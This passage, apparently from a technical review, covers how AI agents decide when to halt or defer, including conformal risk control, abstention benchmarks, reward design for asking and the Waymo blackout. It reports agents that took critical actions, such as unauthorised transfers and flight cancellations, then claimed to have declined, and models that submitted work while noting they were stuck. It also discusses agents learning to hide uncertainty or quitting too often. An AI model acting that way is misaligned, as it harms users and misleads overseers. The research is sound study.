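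Feng and colleagues also tested CORA on 150 phone tasks that people had designed to include harmful steps. Harmful steps that were executed made up 4.37% of all steps in these tasks. On 150 harmless tasks, CORA rarely disturbed ordinary work, calling the Diagnostician on only 0.42% of steps. The formal guarantee didn't apply to these tasks because they came from a different source than the calibration data.

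### Proposed actions and executed actions

Feng and colleagues write that a 1% limit ensures that, on average, no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. Their formula guarantees something weaker, because it divides by all proposed actions, including those the agent didn't execute. Two agents that each propose 10,000 actions show the difference:

| | Executed | Executed and harmful | Share of proposed actions | Share of executed actions |
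|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that rarely halts | 9,000 | 100 | 1% | 1.1% |
| Agent that usually halts | 500 | 100 | 1% | 20% |

Both agents meet the 1% limit, but one in five of the second agent's executed actions is harmful. CORA executed most actions, so its harm rate among executed steps was close to its rate among all steps. On the 150 tasks with harmful steps, the rates were 5.34% and 4.37%. Comparisons with other agents on harm among executed steps are unreliable, because Feng and colleagues report a lower rate among executed steps than among all steps for several of them, which is impossible under their definitions.

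The same problem affects *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026), a system for robot arms. It builds on robots that generate several candidate actions and carry out the one that a scoring model ranks highest. Ranking the candidates doesn't help when all of them are unsafe, so BOKBO adds a learned predictor of safety violations, mostly uses of too much force. The robot abstains if the prediction exceeds a calibrated threshold.

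Singh and colleagues' calibration formula divides the number of decisions that were both executed and unsafe by the total number of calibration decisions, so it limits the joint rate. Their theorem, however, states a limit on the share of executed decisions that are unsafe. The proof uses the standard conformal risk control argument, which supports only the limit on the joint rate.

In Singh and colleagues' tests, 8.6% of the robot's decisions were unsafe without abstention. Suppose a worthless predictor makes the robot execute a random 500 of 1,000 decisions. About 43 of those would be unsafe, which is 4.3% of all decisions and within a 5% limit, but still 8.6% of executed decisions. One of the scores they tested was almost this bad. It was based on disagreement between candidate actions, which they had created by adding random noise to one action, so it mainly measured the amount of noise.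 With that score, the harm rate among executed decisions stayed within 5% in only 12% of random splits of the data. If the theorem were right, the limit would hold on average with any score.

The learned predictor did much better. In simulation, the robot executed 80% of decisions, 3.1% of those were unsafe, and its success rate rose slightly from 68% to 71%. The unsafe share of executed decisions stayed within 5% in 86% of splits in a smaller experiment and 94% in a larger one. Most of the improvement came from the predictor, because with an ordinary threshold chosen on held-out data, which carries no guarantee, the robot still executed 79% of decisions and 3.4% of those were unsafe. Conformal calibration mainly made the results more consistent. The unsafe share ranged from about 2% to 6% across splits, compared with 2% to 14% for the ordinary threshold.

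The definition of harm also affects what the limit means. When Singh and colleagues used the same force limit for every object, they counted 45% of the robot's actions as unsafe, because even expert demonstrations of handling butter usually exceeded it. Separate limits based on expert demonstrations reduced the figure to 8.6%.

The share of executed actions that are harmful is harder to guarantee, because a stricter threshold can raise it. Suppose an agent executes 100 actions and two are harmful. If a stricter threshold blocks 50 of the harmless ones, the harmful share rises from 2% to 4%. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) describes how selecting some cases can also destroy the exchangeability between calibration cases and new ones.

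*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) distinguishes the two rates and offers a method for limiting each. The method for the rate among executed cases evaluates a batch of new cases together, such as a list of possible drugs. With a batch of one, the paper's two measures become the same, so an agent that must decide on each action as it arises gains nothing from the stronger guarantee.

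### Steps and whole tasks

The harm rate per task can also be high when the harm rate per action is low. If an agent takes 50 steps in every task and one step in each task leaks private data, only 2% of its steps are harmful, but every task includes a leak.

Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (*G-CARB*, 2026) showed this with recordings of two language-model agents facing planted instructions. They first set a threshold to limit the harm rate per step. The step rate stayed within its limit, but at three of the four reported settings, harm occurred in 13% to 23% of tasks, as many as with no safeguard.

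They then calibrated the threshold to limit the chance that any harm occurs before the agent stops. For each possible threshold, they replayed the recorded tasks up to the point where the agent would have stopped and checked whether harm had already occurred. This kept the average harm rate per task below the chosen limit, but under the strictest limits the agent stopped in almost every task. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of harm the researchers had defined, such as leaks and unauthorised payments.

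### When the agent changes its own data

Replaying recordings works for Yu and colleagues because their safeguard doesn't affect the agent until it stops the agent permanently. If a safeguard instead returns a reason for blocking an action and lets the agent try again, as Claude Code's auto mode does, the agent's next action may not appear in the recordings. Researchers then need new recordings made with the safeguard running.

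Further training causes a similar problem. Suppose designers calibrate a delivery robot while it drives slowly, and then train it to drive faster. The new trajectories aren't exchangeable with the old ones, even if the streets haven't changed.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use the fact that an agent knows how its own behaviour has changed. It can calculate how likely the old and new policies are to choose each action, and give more weight to past cases that the new policy would produce more often:

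weight = probability under the new policy / probability under the old policy

Suppose a safe old policy took action A 900 times, with 9 harmful results, and action B 100 times, with 10 harmful results. Its harm rate was 1.9%. The new policy would take each action half the time, so each old case of B gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each old case of A gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. With these weights, the estimated harm rate of the new policy is 5.5%.

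If that is too high, the agent can limit how far it departs from the old policy. Prinster and colleagues cap each action's new probability at a multiple of its old one, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. They start with a small cap and raise it until the estimated harm would exceed the user's limit. As in ordinary conformal risk control, the estimate includes an allowance for the next case being harmful. In the example:

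| Cap (multiple of old probability) | Chance of action B | Estimated harm, with allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 29% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 38% | 4.7% |
| 5 (no effect here) | 50% | 6.0% |

With a limit of 4%, the agent would use a cap of 2. It doesn't have to halt whenever it wants to take action B, but it takes B less often than the new policy would.

The guarantee is slightly looser than the user's limit:

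average harm ≤ limit + (the larger of the limit and 1 − limit) × instability

Here harm ranges from 0 to 1, and instability is the relative change in the chosen cap that would result from replacing one calibration case. With a limit of 4% and an instability of 0.01, the guaranteed rate is about 5%. Calculating the exact weights takes too much computation in practice, so Prinster and colleagues used approximations in their experiments.

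In one experiment, a small language model designed sequences that had to obey certain rules, a simplified version of designing biological molecules. Without the method, more than 80% of its proposals eventually broke the rules. The method let the researchers keep the violation rate close to a level they chose, and some moderate limits led to slightly better designs because the model wasted fewer attempts.

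The method needs a safe initial policy and past cases that cover the actions the new policy would take. If the old policy almost never took an action, making that action much more likely would give the next case a very large weight, and the allowance for harm would exceed the limit. The cap therefore keeps the agent close to what it did before. This caution is sensible, but it doesn't show what the unfamiliar action would do.

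Prinster and colleagues also assume that the range of situations stays the same. The agent knows how its own choices have changed, but not how the world has changed. Feng and colleagues try to adjust for some changes in the world by giving more weight to calibration cases from apps that have become more common. They don't claim that this restores the original guarantee. The method also can't adjust for an app that never appeared in the calibration data, because there are no cases to reweight.

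### Dangers outside the calibration data

Singh and colleagues trained BOKBO's predictor on seven tasks and tested it on three others. The median share of executed decisions that were unsafe was 5.2% for handling tomato sauce, 5.7% for milk and 9.4% for ketchup, all above the 5% target. When they added more noise to the candidate actions than the calibration data contained, the share rose to 8.7%, about the same as the robot's normal rate without abstention.

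Better calibration on the same data couldn't solve this problem in general. Suppose robots in two warehouses have identical calibration records, and each enters an unfamiliar area and gets the same score. The floor is sound in one warehouse and about to collapse in the other. Any threshold calculated from the records is the same for both robots, so either both halt or both continue. Distinguishing the two cases would require more information about the floor or an assumption about how danger relates to the score.

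Unfamiliar cases can matter even when they are rare. Suppose a calibrated threshold limits harm to 1% of familiar proposed actions, but 1% of all proposed actions are of a new kind and the trigger halts none of them. If all the new actions are harmful, the total rate of harm can reach 0.99 × 1% + 1%, or 1.99%. This is still small, but it is nearly double the original rate, and the new harms may be much worse than those in the calibration data. A limit on how often harm occurs counts a scratched table and an erased database equally, unless the designers give them different losses.

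A calibrated threshold can sometimes reveal that conditions have changed. If about 5% of familiar trajectories exceed it but 20 of the last 100 trajectories did, an operator has good reason to stop and investigate. Prinster and colleagues recommend a more formal kind of monitoring for the same purpose. A normal alarm rate is much weaker evidence of safety. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrated robot monitors on some tasks, used them on others, and found that scores on successful runs were similar in both. That suggests the false alarm rate will carry over to new tasks, but successful runs can't show whether the monitor will detect a new kind of failure. For example, if a waxed floor doesn't change the robot's scores, the alarm rate will stay normal.

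## Whether well-judged deferral can be trained

A threshold can't separate safe actions from dangerous ones that get similar scores, however carefully designers calibrate it. Training could improve both the scores and the decisions based on them, but it could also teach an agent to defer for the wrong reasons.

### The learning-to-defer objective

Learning to defer means training a model to choose between acting and handing a case to an expert. As *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) explains, the model learns its own predictions and the deferral rule together. The loss on each training case is:

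- the agent's loss, if the agent acts
- the expert's loss plus the cost of asking, if the agent defers

Training minimises the average loss over all cases. If the agent's abilities are fixed, this gives the same deferral rule as minimising the expected loss of a single decision. Learning the abilities and the rule together can do better, because the agent can specialise in the cases it doesn't defer.

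Suppose an agent handles routine and disputed refunds, where each mistake causes a loss of 100 and asking a person causes a loss of 5. The agent gets 4% of routine refunds and 30% of disputed ones wrong, while a person gets 2% and 10% wrong. For a routine refund, the expected loss is 4 from acting and 7 from deferring, so the agent should act. For a disputed refund, the figures are 30 and 15, so it should defer. Getting better at disputed refunds would not help until the agent's error rate fell below 15%, so training can concentrate on the routine ones.

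The objective needs data on the expert's mistakes as well as the agent's, and designers often don't have it. The objective also treats each case as separate, which is rarely true for an agent.

### When an early step limits the later ones

In a task with many steps, the loss from an action includes everything that follows from it. *Designing for Doubt* points out that an early irreversible action can limit which corrections are possible later. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. There is a 30% chance that the next flight has no seat available, and being stranded would be a loss of 200, so cancelling first has an expected loss of 60. Checking with the traveller first has a loss of 5 and keeps the original seat. Checking after the cancellation has the same loss of 5, but the original seat may be gone by then.

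A training reward therefore has to penalise the early cancellation for the later loss. If it penalises only the last step, the agent may learn to apologise well without learning to defer before it cancels.

Good confidence estimates for single steps don't solve this. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps per task and each step is right 98% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, about 67% of tasks will contain no mistake. If all the mistakes fall in the same 2% of tasks, 98% will contain none. A stated confidence of 98% per step is accurate in both cases. Lin and colleagues make the same point formally and argue that the useful quantity is whether stepping in now would change the outcome.

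### How current agents behave

In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, which makes acting right in one and wrong in the other. In one pair, the agent has to confirm that a policy document is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing from it. In the task where it should abstain, the document is marked 2024 but the official register lists 2025.

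A model gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%. Acting at random scores at most 25% on average. For tasks that change something, the researchers check the log for the critical action and also have a language model judge the agent's final message. Refusing and asking for clarification both count as abstaining.

| Model | Acted correctly | Abstained correctly | Both correct |
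|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The top two models are practically tied, but Gemini 3.1 Pro more often acts when it shouldn't, while Opus 4.7 more often fails to act when it should.

An agent can recognise some problems from the request or the list of tools, before it does anything. It can discover others only while working. Averaging the published scores over the 17 models gives the following results:

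| Reason to abstain | When the agent can find it | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary tool is missing | Before acting | 67% |
| A detail is missing | Before acting | 51% |
| The request is ambiguous | Before acting | 39% |
| The action has high stakes | Before acting | 36% |
| The instructions conflict | Before acting | 33% |
| A critical tool fails | While working | 56% |
| A new risk emerges | While working | 55% |
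| Sources of evidence conflict | While working | 28% |

The two groups have almost equal averages, 45% before acting and 46% while working. The kind of problem matters much more, because agents are fairly good at noticing that they can't do something but worse at noticing that they shouldn't do it.

Better detection alone may not stop agents from wrongly going ahead. In 74% of the cases where they did so on tasks whose problems emerged during the work, a tool had already returned the evidence that should have stopped them. The models also weren't more careful when a task involved changing something. They abstained correctly in 58.5% of those tasks and 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information.

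In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have abstained, it took the critical action or delivered the result and then said that it had declined. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each made an unauthorised $500 transfer after acknowledging that the tool for verifying it was missing. An agent's final message alone is therefore poor evidence that it halted.

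The newest models tested were GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are older than the models involved in the July 2026 deletions. Newer models won't necessarily score higher. Between generations, Claude models improved at abstaining by 13 percentage points and Gemini models by 22, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at abstaining.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, found a similar weakness in agents tested on 300 programming and database tasks. They removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each task and let the agent ask a simulated person for them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when given all the facts, but 39.3% when it had to ask, which was still the best result. On programming tasks its success rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%.

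The agents could find most of the gaps only by starting work. Opus 4.6 asked for 61% of the missing facts when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the request. A single check at the start of a task would therefore miss many gaps. Noticing a gap wasn't always enough either. In 45% of the Claude failures that the researchers classed as alignment problems, the model stated in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

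Ordinary training and testing may encourage agents to guess rather than defer. *Designing for Doubt* argues that human raters tend to prefer confident answers, and that most benchmarks give a lucky guess the same credit as a checked answer. It cites a finding that some graders of web agents give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

### Telling an agent that it may quit

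The easiest way to change this is to tell the agent that it can stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models on 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The instructions were harmless but left out important details, such as a request to let Alice Smith in for a delivery that didn't specify which Alice Smith.

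The researchers compared three prompts. The first didn't mention quitting, the second allowed the agent to quit whenever it wanted, and the third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. A colleague who didn't know the details of the experiment wrote the third prompt, so it wasn't tailored to the tasks. A language model then scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

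The permissive prompt raised average safety by 0.17, and the strict one raised it by 0.40. Average helpfulness fell by only 0.01 and 0.03. These are the results for some of the models with the strict prompt:

| Model | Tasks quit | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
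| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

The average loss of helpfulness is small partly because several models rarely quit. Among the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10, which is still a good trade if the scores are right. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that the agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway.

The experiment had no control prompt that urged the agent to be safe without mentioning quitting, so it can't show whether quitting caused the improvement. Plaut, one of the researchers, acknowledges this and plans to add one. All the tasks were also risky. An agent that quits 72% of them might quit many ordinary tasks too, and measuring how many would require harmless versions of the same tasks. The study does show that a few sentences in a prompt can greatly change some models' behaviour, so any training method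 should have to outperform a good prompt.

### The signal that chat training leaves

A trained deferral rule needs some internal signal of when the agent is likely to be wrong. The probabilities that chat models give their answers are poorly calibrated but still help separate right answers from wrong ones. The poor calibration seems to come from the training that turns a text-predicting model into a chat assistant. Before that training, models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Their calibration also improves as they become more capable, which is not the case among chat models. Plaut concludes that chat training distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it.

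Some of this distortion is easy to repair. If a model assigns 90% probability to answers that are correct 70% of the time, a designer can convert 90% to 70%. But a conversion based on some tasks may be wrong for others.

Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, used such a signal to decide when a small model should defer to a larger one. At each step, the small model reasons about the situation and then writes an action. The researchers measure how uncertain it is about the words of the action, for example by their perplexity:

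perplexity = 1 / (typical probability of each word)

The typical probability here is a geometric mean. If an action has three words with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.74 and the perplexity is 1.35. If all three have a probability of 0.99, the perplexity is 1.01. With a threshold of 1.2, the agent would defer the first action and take the second. (The real calculation uses tokens instead of words.)

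To find out where to measure uncertainty, the researchers had GPT-5.2 label 2,411 steps from simulated household tasks as correct or incorrect. Uncertainty about the action and uncertainty about the reasoning were both modest predictors of these labels. The action was the better predictor, with an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.71 depending on the measure, compared with 0.60 to 0.68 for the reasoning.

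On 400 household tasks, the small model Qwen3-80B succeeded 68.3% of the time alone. When it deferred to GPT-5.2 based on perplexity, it succeeded 80.8% of the time, about as often as GPT-5.2 did alone (78.3%). Across the experiments, deferring about 15% of decisions could match the larger model. But deferring at random, with the same average number of requests, raised success to 77.0%. As in CoinRun, much of the benefit came from getting help at all, and choosing when to ask added less.

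Longer reasoning before an action can make a model's uncertainty a worse signal for deferral. In *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat*, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) found that a small model may settle on a bad action early and become more confident in it as it continues to reason. Its uncertainty may then be too low to trigger deferral. They trained a detector to stop the reasoning once the action had stabilised. If the reasoning stops too early, the model still looks uncertain and defers needlessly, so they calibrated the thresholds for stopping and deferring together. This cut reasoning by 43% to 65% on three kinds of task compared with deferral alone.

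### Training an agent to ask

The most direct approach is to reward good questions. In HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized open model. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that addressed a missing fact and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end, it received a reward equal to the share of missing facts it had found, so finding two of four added another 0.5.

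After training on 120 tasks, the model asked more relevant questions, found more of the missing facts and solved more of the held-out tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, though less than training on the same kind of task did. This transfer suggests that the model learned something more general than a list of facts to ask about.

The reward penalizes useless questions only lightly. In a task with four missing facts, a question that finds one adds 0.3 plus 0.25 to the reward, and one that finds nothing subtracts 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of success is above about 15%, so the highest-scoring policy could ask more than five useless questions for each useful one. A busy person would probably want a higher threshold. Every task also had something missing, so the experiment couldn't test whether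 the trained model would ask needless questions about a complete request.

If a model never asks questions, training has none to reward. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards each question by how much information the reply adds, and acknowledges that its reward gives no signal when a run contains no questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) says the information should also help the agent use its tools, which would discourage interesting but useless questions.

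Other methods reward the decision not to answer. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains agents that answer questions by searching. It first estimates how often the model answers each training question correctly, then sets the basic reward for refusing at:

reward for refusing = 1 − chance of answering correctly

If the model is right 80% of the time, answering earns 0.8 on average and refusing earns 0.2, so it should answer. If it is right 30% of the time, answering earns 0.3 and refusing earns 0.7, so it should refuse. A further penalty keeps the model from learning to always answer or always refuse. The break-even point is always 50%, which may be reasonable for a trivia question but is far too low for deleting a database.

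*Abstain-R1* (2026) also rewards a model for explaining what it lacks. The model earns a basic reward for declining an unanswerable question in the right format, and more if its explanation matches the reference explanation. A small model (3 billion parameters) became better at abstaining and explaining without getting worse at answerable questions. Useful explanations matter when an agent halts because the person it consults has to know what to decide.

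None of these rewards takes account of how bad a mistake would be. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) accounted for this by telling models how much worse a mistake was than asking. They tested eight models on predictions such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. If a mistake is four times as bad as asking, and the person asked is always right, the model should act only when its chance of being correct is at least 75%. If a mistake is 50 times as bad, that chance should be at least 98%.

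Without training, the models behaved as if they had very different thresholds. GPT-5-mini acted more often than not once its accuracy was above about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so only above about 91%. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that a mistake carried four times the penalty, and letting it reason first, raised its share of correct decisions from 62.0% to 78.8%. Either change alone made little difference.

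The researchers then trained the same model on worked examples. Each example showed how to take the expected accuracy from the prompt, multiply the chance of error by how many times worse a mistake is than asking, and compare the result with 1. If the accuracy is 91% and a mistake is four times as bad as asking, the result is 0.36, so the model should act. If a mistake is 50 times as bad, the result is 4.5, so it should ask. After training, the model made the right decision essentially every time, even when choosing between films, a task it had not seen in training.

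This is strong evidence that a model can learn the decision rule, but the prompt supplied the accuracy figure, which is the hardest part of the calculation. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed that figure, the trained model invented one, and its share of correct decisions fell to about 84%. An agent in an unfamiliar situation would usually have to estimate this figure itself.

### A proposal for training on consequences

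An untested proposal that combines these ideas is to train the agent to estimate the consequences of its own actions and to use the estimates when deciding whether to ask.

1. The trainers build pairs of tasks that differ in one fact about the consequences. For example, the reset command from earlier could run on the test machine in one task and on the live machine in the other.
2. The agent can look things up before it acts. It then gives a probability for each outcome on a fixed list, such as "customers' records will be lost".
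3. The agent chooses whether to act or ask.
4. The trainers run the proposed action in a disposable copy of the system, whichever choice the agent made, and record what happens.
5. They score the forecast and the decision separately.

In step 4, the agent always finds out what would have happened, unlike the abstaining agent in Liaw and Plaut's model. It could not safely get this information in real work. The list of outcomes has to be fixed because an agent that chose which outcomes to predict could score well with trivial predictions, such as that the screen would change.

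For the forecast, the trainers would use a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to an honest probability. One such rule is the Brier score:

penalty = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the true chance of losing records is 20%. A forecast of 20% has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. The expected penalty is 0.20 for a forecast of 0% and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The agent minimizes its expected penalty by forecasting the true chance.

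For the decision, suppose that losing the records is a loss of 100 and asking is a loss of 5, so the agent should ask when the chance of losing them is above 5%. Three agents attempt the pair of tasks:

| Agent | Forecast on test machine | Forecast on live machine | Total forecast penalty | Decisions | Total decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks which machine it is using | 2% | 95% | 0.003 | Acts, then asks | 5 |
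| Can't tell the machines apart | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | Asks both times | 10 |
| Assumes the command is harmless | 2% | 2% | 0.96 | Acts both times | 100 |

The second agent is honest about its uncertainty and avoids disaster, but does worse than the agent that looked up the relevant fact. Training would therefore reward finding things out, which might have prevented the July database deletion.

Some evidence supports each half of the proposal. Ko and colleagues' model learned to predict the results of programs from records of earlier runs, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's model learned to apply a cost rule to a given probability. We don't yet know whether one agent could learn both and still forecast well in unfamiliar situations. A sandbox also can't reproduce every consequence of an action, such as how someone would react to a message the agent sends.

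### How the training could go wrong

An agent might learn to ask because asking is easier than doing the work. The paired tasks discourage this whenever acting would have been safe, but only if the penalty for asking matches the burden on the person who answers. If a question takes up 20 points' worth of a person's time but training deducts only 5, the agent will learn to ask too often. Trainers can easily overlook this mistake when a simulated person answers instantly and never gets tired. They could also penalise a question more heavily when the agent could have answered it with a quick search.

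The opposite danger is that the agent learns to hide its uncertainty because asking a question interrupts the task. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this if the forecast also decides whether the agent may continue. Suppose the agent estimates a 6% risk, the threshold is 5%, and the agent gets a bonus of 0.2 for finishing without asking. Lowering its forecast to 4.9% increases the expected Brier penalty by only 0.0001, far less than the bonus. The reward for finishing must therefore also include the expected harm. In the example above, the expected loss is 6 for acting at a 6% risk and 5 for asking, so the agent has a reason to ask as long as the bonus is less than 1 on the same scale.

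None of this would stop an agent with harmful goals from hiding its uncertainty after training. Plaut suggests designing the agent to be uncertain about its true objective, which gives it a reason to seek guidance. *Designing for Doubt* describes another defence, a separate check that blocks an action when a required detail, a confirmation of the current state or a necessary approval is missing. In a preliminary test on 144 scenarios with seven families of models, the check blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and scored 75% to 92% for usability when the agent did have authority to act.

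Even an honest agent's probabilities may not carry over from training to real work. In the paired tasks, half of the actions are harmful, whereas in the earlier example only 20 in 10,000 were. Suppose a warning sign is nine times as common before harmful actions as before harmless ones. An action with that sign has a 90% chance of being harmful in training, but only about a 1.8% chance in real work. An agent that kept its training estimate would ask far too often, so trainers would have to add many more harmless tasks or correct the probabilities for the lower rate of harm in real work.

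Good average calibration can hide large errors in particular kinds of work. GPT-5-mini behaved as if its accuracy were 80% on average, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on some groups of loan applications, and overestimated it by as much as 27 points on some groups of online comments. The transfer in HiL-Bench is encouraging evidence that a habit of asking can carry over, and the perfect score on films is encouraging evidence that a decision rule can. Neither result tests whether an agent's own probability estimates carry over.

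Changes over time can also make a confidence signal unreliable. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, tested film recommenders that abstain when confidence is low. Raising the confidence threshold should make the remaining recommendations more accurate. When the main problem was a lack of data about new users or films, the number of past ratings was a good measure of confidence. When the test data came from a later period, the old ratings were plentiful but out of date, and raising the threshold on their number reduced accuracy as often as abstaining at random did. Confidence signals based on ensemble disagreement or the recency of the data worked better, although neither fully solved the problem.

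The same can happen within a single long task. Lin and colleagues followed agents built on four models for up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Some agents were overconfident only late in the task, and averaging over all the steps hid this. An agent that has learned when to ask early in a task may therefore need separate testing for the later stages, when it may already have taken irreversible actions.

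## What halting costs, and when stopping is unsafe

The earlier examples counted every question as a loss of 5 and assumed that an agent does no harm while it waits for an answer. Both assumptions are reasonable for a robot arm holding a bowl above a counter while its owner stands nearby, but much less so for a car in the middle of an intersection, especially if hundreds of other cars are asking for help at the same time.

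### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

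Sometimes, though, a car asked a remote assistant to confirm that it should cross. These assistants answer the car's questions but don't drive it, and the car can reject their advice. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) explained that a car waits until an assistant responds, which usually happens quickly. The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars remained stopped at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

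Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That total includes stops for reasons other than dark signals, such as ordinary traffic. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, counted at least 63 cars that someone had to retrieve.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. The agency acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars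 from those of the blackout.

Waymo blamed the backlog of confirmation requests. It had introduced the checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reported that some experts at first suspected the blackout had cut the cars' cellular connections.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, had already called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, according to Fortune, because Waymo couldn't help so many of them at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble, and he worried about what would happen in an earthquake.

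Koopman's point about capacity seems right, but the line between operations and software is less clear than it sounds. The rule that made a car ask and then wait was built into the cars, and Waymo later changed both the cars and its operations. It added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to tell cars that a whole region has lost power. At a March 2026 hearing, a Waymo director said that cars with this information no longer need to ask at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

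That fixed one cause of mass halting, but Waymo cars again contributed to gridlock on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to the city for fireworks. The mayor's letter to the state cited reports that the manual overrides for emergency workers had not worked as designed (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Later that month, a congressman proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews (Pho, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026).

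### How each trigger would treat a dark signal

Waymo's account doesn't identify which measurement triggers a car's request for help, so any comparison of triggers here is hypothetical. Suppose a car's training included few dark traffic signals, but the car has learned the rule for crossing at one.

An input-novelty trigger would stop the car because the scene looks unusual. Cars at other dark traffic signals would get similar novelty scores and stop too. More training on dark signals would lower the scores, but the fleet could still halt together at the next unusual sight, such as smoke from a large fire.

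With an outcome trigger, the car would use its world models to predict what happens if it stops, yields and then crosses. If the other drivers are taking turns, the models should all predict that crossing is safe, and the car goes. If one driver is ignoring the rule, the predictions diverge and the car holds back at that intersection only. This should produce fewer requests, and only from places where a person might help. A surge is still possible, because many drivers may become hard to predict at once in a blackout.

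Another advantage of an outcome trigger is that a world model can predict the consequences of stopping, as it can for any other action. A novelty score for the scene can't show whether crossing, waiting at the line or pulling over is best.

But even a good prediction for one car could miss the jam. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he points out that this is hard to fix if a company treats each car as independent. Answering requests in the order they arrive may release a car that can't move because the one in front is still waiting.

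Waymo's cars were too hesitant in the blackout, but making them bolder everywhere would be the wrong response because they were not hesitant enough in another unusual situation, construction zones. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after its cars drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the country (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

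### Five hundred cars with a question

A simple queue shows how quickly remote help can fail. Suppose 20 operators look after 500 cars, and each operator takes two minutes to answer a request. Together they can answer 600 requests an hour. If each car asks for help once an hour, at random times, the operators keep up and the average wait is only about 12 seconds.

Now suppose a blackout makes each car ask four times an hour. Requests arrive at a rate of 2,000 an hour, and the backlog starts to grow by 1,400 an hour. It can't grow at that rate for long, because a waiting car doesn't ask again:

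| Time since the blackout began | Cars waiting or being helped |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | about 220 |
| 30 minutes | about 300 |
| Eventually | 350 |

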